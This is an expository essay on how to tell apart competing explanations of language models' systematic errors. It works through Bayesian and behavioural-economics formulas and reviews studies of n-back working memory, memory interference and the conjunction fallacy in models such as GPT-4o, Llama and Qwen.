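# Telling apart competing cognitive explanations of a language model's systematic errors

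## What the rival explanations say and what each predicts

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People use such programs to answer questions, make forecasts and compare options. Researchers who test them keep finding systematic errors, or biases, which are departures from a stated correct answer, or from a rational benchmark, that recur in the same direction. For example, a model's estimates may drift towards a number mentioned in passing. Psychologists and economists have studied similar errors in people since the 1970s, so their explanations are the natural ones to try first, but usually more than one fits. The choice between them matters in practice because a clearer question will help a model that misread its task but not one that gives its evidence too much weight.

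Suppose a language model must estimate how far the temperature in a tank is from its usual level. Past records put the best guess at 0. A gauge then shows 10, and the question states that the gauge and the records deserve equal trust, so the right estimate is 5. The model answers 7.5, and it overshoots in the same proportion when the testers change the figures. It may have given the gauge too much weight. It may have treated the reading as the latest value in a series and carried most of it forward. It may have exaggerated the chances of whatever the reading made more likely, or it may have partly remembered a textbook exercise. Each of these can produce exactly 7.5.

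### Processes, descriptions and origins

A cognitive explanation is a claim about the steps that lead from the question to the wrong answer. "The language model overshoots" only describes the error, and much of the research on bias in language models goes no further. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 language models and found average rates of bias-consistent answers between 17.8 and 57.3 per cent. In one example, a language model is told that 130,000 people travelled on Florida's interstates last year and then asked how many people live there. An answer in the hundreds of thousands counts as anchoring, since the true figure is above 20 million. Counting such answers cannot show whether a language model started from 130,000 and adjusted too little, copied the number's order of magnitude, or had no information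 about Florida's population.

Some researchers explicitly use psychological terms only to describe behaviour. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark for four families of bias, uses "cognitive bias" for behaviour that resembles human bias, without making any claim about the process that produces it. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, do the same with every psychological term they use. Economists face a similar problem, because a formula can fit a person's choices without matching how the person made them. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, remark that theories built for a single kind of choice typically describe behaviour without explaining the mechanism.

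Where an error came from is a separate question from what process produces it. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, list three sources of bias: human text that contains human errors, the design of the network, and later training on the ratings of people who have biases of their own. An explanation of an error's origin is often compatible with an explanation of the process behind it. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), discussing whether language models have minds in *Deflating Deflationism*, argue that one explanation displaces another only if accepting the first means rejecting the second. For example, a program that learned to predict the next word may still be able to do sums, since predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is a sum. Similarly, a language model might have learned from human writing to overrate new evidence, in which case both explanations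 would be true. The two conflict when the origin accounts for the error without the proposed process, as when the model recites a stored answer without weighing any evidence.

### Four explanations from psychology and economics

**Limited attention** means giving some available information less weight than it deserves, so that judgments stay near a default. Gabaix, in *Behavioral inattention*, a handbook chapter of 2019, expresses it with a weight m between 0 and 1:

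perceived value = m × true value + (1 − m) × default

At m = 1 the judge uses the true value, and at m = 0 the judge uses only the default. In a standard example, a shopper with m = 0.5 treats an item priced at $10 plus $1 sales tax as if it cost $10.50 in total. Across the studies Gabaix gathered, the average estimate of m was 0.44.

**Extrapolation** means projecting recent values forward more strongly than the process warrants. Many series drift back towards their average, and persistence, written ρ, is the share of a deviation that carries over to the next period. If ρ is 0.5 and today's value lies 10 above average, the best forecast for tomorrow is 5 above. An extrapolator works with an assumed persistence that exceeds the true one:

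forecast deviation = assumed persistence × latest deviation, where assumed persistence > ρ

**Overconfidence** covers several things in ordinary speech, including an inflated view of one's own ability. Here it means treating one's own judgment or information as more reliable than it is. The useful quantity is precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, so that a source with little scatter has high precision. For bell-shaped (normal) uncertainty, a rational judge combines an earlier belief and a new signal in proportion to their precisions:

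estimate = (prior precision × prior mean + signal precision × signal) ÷ (prior precision + signal precision)

An overconfident judge uses the same formula but sets the signal's precision too high. This pulls the estimate towards the signal and makes the judge too sure of the estimate.

**Representativeness** means judging how likely something is by how well it resembles a type or fits a description. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022), in *Overreaction and Diagnostic Expectations in Macroeconomics*, illustrate it with the hair colour of the Irish. Red hair is commoner in Ireland than elsewhere, so red-haired examples come to mind easily, and people overestimate their number although dark-haired Irish people outnumber them. The formal account, known as diagnostic expectations, multiplies each true probability by a ratio that measures how distinctive the outcome is:

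judged probability ∝ true probability × (probability in this group ÷ probability in the comparison group)^θ

The sign ∝ means that the results need rescaling to add up to 1, and θ sets the strength of the distortion, with θ = 0 for a rational judge. If, using illustrative round figures, 10 per cent of people in Ireland and 2 per cent elsewhere have red hair, then θ = 1 raises the judged share in Ireland from 10 to about 38 per cent.

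In forecasting, the "group" is what the judge knows now and the comparison is what the judge knew before the news. For normally distributed quantities the standard version then shrinks to a short sum:

diagnostic forecast = rational forecast + θ × (rational forecast now − rational forecast before the news)

The term in brackets is the latest revision, and the judge counts it more than once. Bordalo and his co-authors report survey-based estimates that forecasters react to news about twice as strongly as is rational, which corresponds to θ near 1.

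### Three routes to the same wrong answer

All four explanations can be applied to the tank example with the same numbers. The prior mean is 0 with precision 1, and the signal is 10 with precision 1. A reading that far from the prior mean would be very unlikely under these assumptions, but the numbers are chosen only to keep the arithmetic short. The rational estimate is (0 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5. An inattentive judge with m = 0.5 and a default of 0 gets 2.5. An overconfident judge who sets the signal's precision at 3 gets (0 + 30) ÷ 4 = 7.5. A diagnostic judge with θ = 0.5 adds half of the revision from 0 to 5 and also gets 7.5. An extrapolator who treats the reading as the last value in a series, and carries forward 75 per cent of it when 50 per cent would be right, gets 7.5 too.

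The direction of the error therefore helps narrow down the explanations. Underreaction means changing a belief less than a Bayesian reasoner would on the same evidence, and overreaction means changing it more. An answer of 7.5 is an overreaction, which is evidence against an inattentive judge whose default is 0 but doesn't distinguish among the other three explanations. Choosing among those requires a discriminating prediction, which is a result that one explanation predicts and a rival rules out.

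Two further questions supply candidates. One asks for a range as well as a single number, and the other repeats the task after a warning that the gauge is unreliable and has a precision of only 0.25.

| Judge | First answer | Standard deviation of the judge's belief | Answer after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 5 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Inattentive (m = 0.5) | 2.5 | Not fixed by the formula | 1 |
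| Overconfident (triples the signal's precision) | 7.5 | 0.50 | 4.3 |
| Diagnostic (θ = 0.5, equal variances) | 7.5 | 0.71 | 3 |
| Extrapolating (carries forward 75%) | 7.5 | Not fixed by the formula | 7.5 |

The overconfident judge believes that the total precision is 4, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. The diagnostic judge has the wrong centre but the right standard deviation, about 0.71. Intervals that are too narrow therefore favour overconfidence, while intervals of the right width around the wrong number favour the diagnostic account. The warning does not change the extrapolator's answer of 7.5, because the extrapolator's rule ignores how reliable a reading is. But it separates the extrapolator from the overconfident judge less clearly than the table suggests. An overconfident judge who triples whatever precision the question states will drop to 4.3, but one who holds a fixed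 belief that the gauge has precision 3 will ignore the warning and also repeat 7.5.

The interval test can also fail. Standard diagnostic expectations assume that the comparison belief has the same variance as the current one, so only the centre moves. *Smooth Diagnostic Expectations* (Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo, 2024) drops that assumption and compares the current belief with the actual earlier belief, including its spread. News usually narrows uncertainty, and the diagnostic judge now exaggerates that narrowing too. In the tank example, θ = 0.5 now gives an estimate of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.63. With θ = 2, the judge gives 7.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same answer as the overconfident judge. This happens because dividing the new belief by the old one leaves only the evidence, so overweighting that ratio counts the evidence again, for a total of three times when θ = 2.

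Telling the judge that the tank has become more erratic might distinguish these two explanations, whereas further questions about that one estimate will not. Given this news, Bianchi and his co-authors' formula exaggerates the increase in uncertainty and produces intervals that are too wide, while a judge who merely overrates a gauge has no reason to widen them beyond the correct width.

The labels also overlap. Gabaix writes misjudged persistence as a form of inattention, in which the judge mixes the true persistence of a series with a default persistence. If the true value is 0.5, the default is 1 ("tomorrow will be like today") and m is 0.5, the perceived persistence is 0.75, so the inattentive judge overestimates persistence just as the extrapolator does. He treats inflated precision the same way, with a high precision as the default. He calls this unity of behavioural economics tentative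 and partly his own speculation. "Limited attention" therefore predicts nothing definite until someone specifies the default. With a default of 0 for the tank's temperature it predicts 2.5, and with a default of full persistence it predicts 7.5.

### How an experiment can separate them

Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, asked 124 students at Osaka University to forecast a number series over 40 rounds. Every student saw the exact formula behind the series, so ignorance of the rule could not easily explain a mistake. The persistence was 0 for half of the students, meaning that each value was a fresh draw around 75, and 0.6 for the other half. Within each half, some students received a noisy private signal of the current value before forecasting it, and the rest received no signal.

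The design removes, one at a time, the conditions that the explanations depend on. Without a private signal, students can't be overconfident about one. With zero persistence, news about today carries no information about tomorrow, so on the researchers' reading of diagnostic expectations, students have nothing to exaggerate. The students also forecast the current and next values together, which let the researchers work out how much persistence each student assumed. Only extrapolation predicts that students assume more persistence than there is.

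The researchers measured overreaction by regressing the forecast error (outcome minus forecast) on the preceding forecast revision. A negative coefficient means overreaction, that is, outcomes tend to fall short of forecasts that were revised upward. The coefficient was negative in all four groups, including −0.68 in the group with neither signals nor persistence, where overconfidence in a signal cannot be the cause. Assumed persistence was 0.64 in that group and 0.54 in the group with signals but no persistence, although true persistence was 0 in both. Duffy and his co-authors conclude that extrapolation, alone or with overconfidence, drove the overreaction in 80 per cent of the students who overreacted, and overconfidence alone in 13 per cent.

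One of their results, however, favors overconfidence. With signals and zero persistence, extrapolation predicts a coefficient of zero and overconfidence predicts a negative coefficient. The measured coefficient was −0.31. The researchers accept that there was evidently some overconfidence, so the experiment supports a mixture of the two, with extrapolation as the larger part. Outside the laboratory, Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, also judge that a mixture fits survey forecasts of the economy, in this case noisy, scattered information combined with over-extrapolation.

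The measure of assumed persistence also needs scrutiny when this design is applied to language models, because it rises whenever the forecast for tomorrow resembles the forecast for today. A person might make similar forecasts because they believe in momentum, but a language model might just be writing the same number twice.

### Explanations specific to language models

Some facts about how language models work are necessary here. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every possible next token it computes a score, the logit, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

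probability of a token ∝ exp(logit ÷ temperature)

The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The temperature setting controls how often the program draws tokens with lower logits. If two candidate tokens have logits that differ by 1, the one with the higher logit is chosen in 73 per cent of the draws between them at temperature 1 and 88 per cent at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the program always takes the token with the highest logit. Logits show researchers how close a language model came to a different answer, but companies do not always expose them. Sun and his co-authors had neither logits nor temperature control for the GPT and Gemini systems they tested.

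In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can show at which stage an error appeared, but it may not show what process produces the error.

These facts allow explanations that rarely apply to people in a laboratory, or that take a different form for them. One is memorisation, since a language model may have seen the test question, or one much like it, during training. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon who receives the injured boy says "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the mother. Language models still gave that answer when testers changed the story so that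 the mother had died. If memorisation is the cause, the error should occur with the familiar wording and become less common in a new problem with the same structure. It is hard to say how new the problem has to be. Changing the names may not be enough, and people also do better on tests that look familiar.

A language model may also err because it misread the task. In the tank example, it might be answering a question about the gauge's next reading. The form of the input can also cause errors. Language models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry", and Grzankowski and his co-authors attribute this to tokens, because the model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. They compare the failure to poor eyesight and distinguish competence, the ability a system has, from performance, what it shows on a given occasion. If a misread task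 or the form of the input explains the error, then clearer wording, a worked example or a different input format should reduce it while the evidence in the problem stays the same.

If a language model is copying from the prompt, the text it receives, then numbers and phrases there can carry over into its answer regardless of what they mean. If the tank has a serial number of 30, the model's answers should drift upwards, even though the serial number is not evidence of anything. (An advocate of limited attention could reply that 30 has become the default, which is one more reason to specify the default in advance.) Copying can extend to whole patterns of behaviour. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave language models scientific reports on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The size of the bias in the report predicted the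 size of the bias the models then showed.

Another possible explanation is random variation. A single answer of 7.5 may be one draw from a wide scatter centred on 5, in which case there is no systematic error. Asking the same question many times shows whether this is so. Noise can still bias the average answer near the end of a scale. For example, estimates of a probability close to zero can err much further upwards than downwards. Setting the temperature to 0 removes sampling randomness, so any error that remains has another source, at least for that wording of the question.

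### Errors that look human

Language models learn from human-written text, which contains human mistakes and many descriptions of them. A language model can reproduce an error simply by reproducing that text. Yechiam and Tarabeih found loss aversion in their language models even when the text explicitly presented it as a bias. They also describe language models inferring human preferences from behaviour that has no logical bearing on preferences, so a model can show a human-looking bias that the people behind the data did not have.

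A better test of likeness is whether the error changes with circumstances as the human error does. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) applied this test to mental load, which changes some human biases. Language models told to act like humans reproduced the biases accurately, but in most cases they failed to reproduce the effect of load on those biases when their instructions did not explicitly mention bias. The paper concludes that matching the biases does not confirm that a model is simulating human thought.

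Disappearing errors are just as ambiguous. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that on classic cognitive tests, the latest commercial language models no longer make the bias-related errors that earlier studies recorded. The models may reason better, or they may have learned the tests along with the published answers. Only testing them on new problems can distinguish these explanations.

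The word "attention" can cause a similar confusion. In economics it is the weight m, which a researcher infers by comparing how far an answer moved with how far it should have moved. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, attention is a mechanism that passes information between positions in the text. At each position it computes weights over the available positions and uses them to mix those positions' contents. The network repeats this across many layers, and other parts of the network transform the result in between.

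Sun and his co-authors see a natural analogy between attention in the economist's sense and a network's attention mechanism, and some of the research that Song and her co-authors survey attributes failures on hard tasks to the mechanism spreading its focus too thinly. The analogy is a hypothesis that needs testing, because the mechanism could carry the gauge's reading of 10 perfectly to the place where the answer forms, and later layers could still discount it by half. An economist would then measure m = 0.5 even though the attention mechanism had passed on the full reading.

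## Failing a memory test: limited capacity or a misunderstood task

A language model that misreads a task usually still answers in the right format, so its mistakes can look like a limit on its abilities. Researchers have checked for such misreadings with tests of working memory, the short-term memory people use to add up a few prices in their heads. In the n-back task, a standard test for people, letters appear one at a time, and the person says whether each one matches the letter n steps earlier. People typically find 1-back easy and do much worse at 3-back.

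Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, tested GPT-3.5 on 50 sequences of 24 letters at each level from 1-back to 3-back. They scored the answers with d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes matches from non-matches and is 0 for guessing. They treated a d′ of about 1 as a sign of a capacity limit. GPT-3.5 fell to about that level at 3-back, so they put its capacity at around three, close to the human figure, and suggested that the network's design might be responsible. The 2026 survey by Song and colleagues still cites this study as evidence that language models have limited working memory.

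The comparison with people is odd, because a person has to remember letters that have vanished, whereas the whole sequence stays in a language model's input. A capacity of about three items also fits badly with results from other memory tests. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, found that six language models scored roughly as well as people on n-back but could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, while people manage about seven. The models had more trouble when they had to manipulate the digits, and their accuracy at reversing a string of 15 ranged from 0 to 83 per cent.

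### Which task do the errors fit?

Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, suspected that some language models were doing the wrong version of the task. They reused the earlier letter sequences but changed the answer format. A language model now had to name the letter it was comparing with, as in "p and k are different". An error could then be checked against other rules. Suppose the task is 2-back and the letters are k, t, p, t, t:

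| Letter shown | Correct 2-back answer | Answer under a 1-back rule |
|---|---|---|
| k | none, different | none, different |
| t | none, different | k, different |
| p | k, different | t, different |
| t | t, identical | p, different |
| t | p, different | t, identical |

At the third letter both rules give the verdict "different", and only the named letter separates them. Hu and Lewis therefore scored the named letters. All eight language models scored 1.00 on 1-back, and then they split into three groups:

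| Group | Language models | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Qwen 1.5 14B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | 0.09–0.15 | 0.08–0.22 |
| Middle | GPT-3.5, Gemma 2 27B | 0.51–0.57 | 0.36–0.43 |
| Strong | Qwen 2 72B, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81–0.99 | 0.84–0.93 |

They then examined one language model from each group more closely: Qwen 1.5 14B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. For each sequence they wrote three full sets of answers, correct for 1-back, 2-back and 3-back respectively, and measured how much probability the model gave to the letters named in each set. They did this with instructions alone, and again after showing the model a solved sequence of 24 letters. Under 2-back instructions, Qwen gave the 1-back answers the highest probability both times. Gemma gave the 1-back answers the highest probability with instructions alone, but the 2-back answers after the solved example. Llama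 gave the 2-back answers the highest probability with instructions alone.

The next test measured how accuracy changed along the sequence, with each language model continuing from its own earlier answers. On 2-back, Qwen gave 1-back answers almost throughout. Gemma began with 2-back answers, but 1-back answers became more common about halfway through. On 3-back, Gemma shifted to 2-back answers much sooner. Llama followed the correct rule on both tasks, though its accuracy declined slowly on 3-back.

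Hu and Lewis suspected that Gemma's earlier errors were causing later ones. To test this, they gave it the correct instructions and demonstration, followed by a prewritten history of 1-back answers, and let it continue. The longer this history was, the more Gemma kept answering as if the task were 1-back. A history of correct answers had a much weaker effect in moving it towards the correct rule. This is a form of copying from the prompt, though in the ordinary test the model has written that part of the prompt itself.

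### What survives in each group

For the weak group, the pattern of errors is much more informative than the error rate. If a language model scores 0.09 on 2-back but names the previous letter nearly every time, it is reliably retrieving the wrong letters, so the low score is not good evidence of a severe memory failure. Hu and Lewis also coached Qwen 1.5 14B on sequences of only four letters, correcting it after each. In ten attempts it never got two in a row right, although such short sequences put almost no load on memory. But its answers did not consistently follow a 1-back rule. Given k, l, b, l, it compared b with the l before it, as 1-back requires, and then compared the last l with the earlier l, as 2-back requires. It is therefore safer to conclude that the model failed to grasp the task than that it was doing 1-back.

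When the format required the language models to recite the last few letters before answering, even the weak group improved greatly, so the letters were evidently available to them. But reciting also changes the task, because it puts the needed letter into the answer just before the comparison.

A fixed capacity limit does not explain the middle group's drift either. The load in 2-back is the same at the twentieth letter as at the fifth, so a memory store that is too small should cause errors from the beginning. However, the number of earlier letters that might be confused with the right one does grow, and that could produce the first error, which the planted histories do not explain. Hu and Lewis say only that poor performance is due "at least in part" to misunderstanding the task or failing to keep following it. Their published curves for this group also come from Gemma, so the case against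 a capacity limit in GPT-3.5 rests partly on analogy.

Llama 3.1 70B understood the task, but its accuracy still fell as n grew. At 10-back it named 57 per cent of letters correctly, or 72 per cent when its prompt first worked through examples of every level from 1-back to 10-back. With those examples, its answers of "identical" or "different" were right 85 per cent of the time. These figures are somewhat inflated, because they seem to include the opening positions, where the correct answer is "none". They correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 1,200, which is the total number of positions in 50 sequences of 24 letters. If Llama got all ten opening positions right in every 10-back sequence, it named only about 26 per cent of the remaining letters correctly without the extra examples, and about 51 per cent with them.

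The probabilities Llama assigned to possible answers are better evidence that it understood the task. From 1-back to 9-back, it gave the most probability to answers that fit the stated n, and it gave other answers less probability the further their rule was from n. Misunderstanding the task is therefore a poor explanation for Llama's decline, though extra examples improved its performance, which means that some of the difficulty lay in how the prompt conveyed the task.

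These 2024 results come from language models that are now several generations old, but the wrong-task pattern has since appeared in slightly newer ones. *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen2.5 models, one of which could read images, on a task that involved a mark moving around a grid. The study then checked which lag best fitted the models' preference for answering "match". The best fit was a lag of 1, whether the instructions said 1-, 2- or 3-back.

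### Finding the right letter and using it

The decline that remains could come from the network's attention mechanism. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights over earlier positions. Hu and Lewis measured how much weight each head gave to the correct source letter when the model named a letter. On 2-back, better performance did not always come with more weight on that letter. The highest average for any head was 72 per cent in Qwen 2 72B and 39 per cent in the much weaker Qwen 1.5 14B, but no more than 9 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B, the best performer of all. The direction of cause is also unclear, because a model that misinterprets the task as 1-back does not need to attend to the letter two back. Hu and Lewis did not alter the heads to test whether attention caused the errors.

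Gong and Zhang, in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, proposed that self-attention sets the limit because it spreads its weight too thinly to pick out one position. However, Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, trained a two-layer transformer to solve working-memory tasks perfectly, so the basic design does not impose the limit. They argue that the limit comes from interference, because pretrained language models mix several remembered items together internally and must suppress the irrelevant ones to answer.

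Gong, who was also first author on the GPT-3.5 study, tested these two explanations against each other in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (October 2026), using 15 language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The prompt always showed the correct answers to earlier letters, so errors could not accumulate. Gong also checked whether the models were doing the wrong task, and found that a different n than the one instructed fitted the answers best in only 14 of 90 cases. Performance still declined, from a median d′ of 2.57 at 1-back to 0.52 at 6-back.

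Most of the false matches came from lures, letters that repeat the current one at the wrong distance. At 2-back, the language models answered "match" to 79 per cent of lures one step away from the correct position and to 4 per cent of other non-matches. Imprecise attention and interference both predict this. The two explanations differ on where attention should be when a language model misses a true match. Gong found that in these misses the heads most important to the task usually attended to the correct letter. They attended elsewhere in a median of 16 per cent of misses at 2-back and 7 per cent at 3-back.

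Gong then sharpened the attention of the networks' main heads, which raised d′ by a median of 0.05. Halving the internal information about the letter at every earlier position except the correct one raised it by 0.60, whereas removing a random component of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence against imprecise attention as the main cause of errors in most of these language models. The evidence is weaker for the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, where the heads were not focused on the correct letter in 68 per cent of misses at 2-back.

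The language models may also have misread the task as asking whether a letter had appeared recently. Gong's check would miss this, because it considered only rules of the form "match the letter k steps back". A language model that misread the task this way would accept most lures, and these language models accepted lures almost as often as true matches, which they identified about 81 per cent of the time. The intervention would help such a language model too, because blurring every letter except the correct one leaves only one clear letter to recognise. Gong found that a simple classifier could tell lures from true matches almost perfectly using the networks' internal activity, but a language model can hold this information without treating it as relevant to the question. Adding many solved examples in which lures count as non-matches might separate the two explanations, since the examples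 should correct a loose reading of the task but do less to reduce interference.

### Old values that block new ones

Interference also appears in tasks that don't require counting steps. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave language models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat", and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates, and the typical error was an earlier value from the same category. When prompted to first describe where the answers were, the models correctly placed them at the end of the stream but were no more accurate, so a misunderstood task is an unlikely explanation.

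Telling the language models to forget earlier values barely helped. Inserting a fake exchange in the middle of the stream of updates helped more. In it, a user asked for the current values and an assistant supplied made-up ones, as if that task were finished. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45.

Wang and Sun also kept the stream the same and varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right when asked for two and less than 5 per cent right when asked for 46. Neither input length nor the amount of old material can explain that difference, since both stayed the same, but a request for 46 values also requires a much longer answer. Wang and Sun still interpret their results as signs of a single limited resource, comparable to human working memory.

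In *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 language models the same kind of stream and asked for either the first value in each category or the latest. If both questions drew on a single capacity, models that did well on one should have done well on the other. But the two scores were almost unrelated, with one accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation in the other. OpenAI's o1 ranked first at recalling first values and 35th at recalling the latest.

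The errors differed too. When asked for the latest value, the language models most often gave an older one from the same category (56 per cent of errors), but when asked for the first value, they most often gave none (51 per cent). All 39 models recalled first values better than latest values, though the gap was small for Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the newest models tested, which scored 178 for first values and 170 for latest values on a scale where perfect accuracy is about 200.

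## Probability judgments that break the rules: resemblance, memorised text or noise

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the Linda problem, a short question about probability that most people get wrong. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is it more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement?

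People tend to choose the longer description. It can't be the more probable one, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The conjunction rule states this in general:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Psychologists call the error the conjunction fallacy, and many language models commit it too. As with the n-back task, the models may have a real weakness, or they may be answering a different question from the one the researchers intended.

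### Explanations for the error

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to representativeness. Linda resembles a typical feminist much more than a typical bank teller, so the description that mentions feminism fits her better, and people judge probability by that fit.

Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024) list two other explanations in *Meaningless is better*. The first, which they credit to the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues, is that people misunderstand "and". The word doesn't always mean that both conditions must hold. A discount for students and pensioners, for example, is open to anyone who is either. If the longer description means that Linda is a bank teller or a feminist or both, it really is more probable. "Probable" is also ambiguous. In ordinary speech it can mean plausible, and the longer description arguably makes a more plausible story. The second explanation is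 that people average the probabilities of the parts. Someone who gives Linda a 5 per cent chance of being a bank teller and an 80 per cent chance of being a feminist would then give the combination about 42 per cent.

Noise may also explain these errors. A person may compare two rough estimates, which will sometimes come out in the wrong order if the true probabilities are close. But if noise affects both options alike, people should choose the longer description no more than half the time, because it is never the more probable one.

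Memorised text matters mainly because it can hide the error in language models. The Linda problem and its solution appear in many books and articles, so a model may answer the famous version correctly and still fail on a new one.

### Making the added detail irrelevant

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, wrote new problems with the same logic and then changed some of the words. They say a language model has a token bias if such changes shift its answers in a predictable direction even though the logic stays the same.

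One of their tests used 400 problems. Most gave a short story and two options, the longer of which added a purpose or a reason. For example, Michelle is very hungry and finds her refrigerator empty. Is she more likely to buy food, or to buy food because she found nothing to eat at home? The other problems were about diseases and their symptoms. Each problem had a second version in which the added detail was unrelated to the story.

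Every language model answered both versions of each problem. The researchers then looked only at the pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. If the detail made no difference, these pairs should split about evenly, like tosses of a coin. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, 360 pairs went from wrong to right when the detail became irrelevant, and only 5 went from right to wrong. (The article's text describes this as a decline in one place, but its counts show an improvement.)

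GPT-4o therefore failed at least 90 per cent of the original problems, which is far too many for noise alone to explain. A general preference for longer options doesn't explain the result either, because the irrelevant details also made their options longer. Representativeness explains it, but so does averaging, since an irrelevant detail is usually improbable and lowers the average. A language model that took "likely" to mean "makes a good story" would show the same pattern.

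Solved examples in the prompt helped GPT-4o a great deal. With one example the split was 33 to 0, and with three it was 1 to 0, because GPT-4o then answered nearly everything correctly. The examples may have cleared up a misunderstanding. GPT-4o could also have learned to choose the shorter option without learning why it was correct, since the correct answer was always the option with a single event. Examples helped Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus less, and with three of them its pairs still split 140 to 9.

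Hints also improved performance in every comparison. They ranged from a remark that this was a "Linda Problem" to a full explanation with an instruction to choose the single event. The full explanation almost gives the model the answer. If the remark alone is enough to correct the error, the model must already have known something relevant and failed to use it.

The test used by Jiang and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that most language models depend on superficial patterns and do not reason genuinely. It compares the models with an ideal reasoner whose only mistakes are random, so people would fail it too if a fitting detail sways their judgment.

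### Renaming Linda

Another of their tests gave each language model a solved example before every question. The example was the original Linda problem in one version and a problem about a man called Bob in the other. The 500 questions were the same in both versions.

GPT-4 Turbo got 110 questions right after Linda but wrong after Bob, and 13 right after Bob but wrong after Linda. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the counts were 253 and 18. GPT-4o showed no such drop (14 and 18), but did when it reasoned step by step (64 and 22). The researchers interpret the drops as a bias towards the name "Linda", which appears often in the literature on the fallacy.

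But the two examples differ in much more than the name. Bob's biography describes a keen environmentalist, and in both of his options he works for a renewable energy company. That job fits him well, whereas Linda's job at the bank doesn't fit her. The correct answer also comes first in Linda's example and second in Bob's, and the article's procedure for writing most of the test questions puts the correct answer first. If the researchers kept that order, a language model could do well after Linda's example and badly after Bob's just by copying the position of the answer.

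A cleaner experiment would change only the name. Another would keep Linda's example and reverse its options. If the drop came from memorised text about Linda, it should appear only in the first experiment, and if it came from copying, it should appear only in the second.

The same article has a better test of familiarity, based on a well-known puzzle about finding the fastest of 25 horses in as few races as possible. GPT-4 and Claude did significantly worse when the puzzle used other animals, such as bunnies, instead of horses. This change doesn't affect the arithmetic, and the puzzle doesn't involve resemblance, so memorised wording is a good explanation for the drop.

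Familiar names can also create the resemblance. The researchers replaced the celebrities in 100 problems with unknown people. One problem was whether the first show of Taylor Swift's next tour was more likely to be a flop, or to be a flop but followed by more than a million ticket sales. With no examples in the prompt, replacing the celebrity changed GPT-4o's answer from wrong to right on 19 problems and from right to wrong on 3. The detail about ticket sales fits Swift only because of what the language model has read about her, so removing her name removes both familiarity and resemblance.

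### Replacing words with meaningless strings

Chadimová and colleagues did this more thoroughly. They used a newer question: is a woman with long hair and a colourful coat, who sits reading in the corner of a café, more likely to be an artist, or an artist who likes to read? They replaced the suggestive words with strings such as "b321", with or without neutral descriptions such as "a location". The table shows how many answers were correct.

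| Version of the question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Strings with neutral descriptions | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Strings alone | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Original words with neutral descriptions | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Correct answers rose from 0 of 80 to 13 of 40 with neutral descriptions and 14 of 40 without descriptions. These totals overstate how general the effect was. Gemini declined to choose in 19 of its 20 original attempts, and the researchers counted those as errors. Without Gemini, the figures are 0 of 60, 13 of 30 and 4 of 30. Removing the neutral descriptions also had opposite effects on GPT-4 and Gemini, which a simple loss of resemblance doesn't explain.

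The replacement doesn't remove resemblance completely, either. Both versions with strings included a note that the hobby was "possibly linked" to the activity, so a language model could still infer that the extra detail fitted the scene. Some of the models' explanations mentioned this link, while others mentioned that the longer option was more specific or provided more content. These explanations may not describe what produced the answers, but a preference for detail would account for all twenty of Llama 2 70B's wrong answers to these two versions. That preference can't be very strong, because in Jiang and colleagues' test the same model usually did better when the longer option contained an irrelevant detail (215 pairs to 3). Perhaps extra detail determines the answer only when the content gives no reason to reject it.

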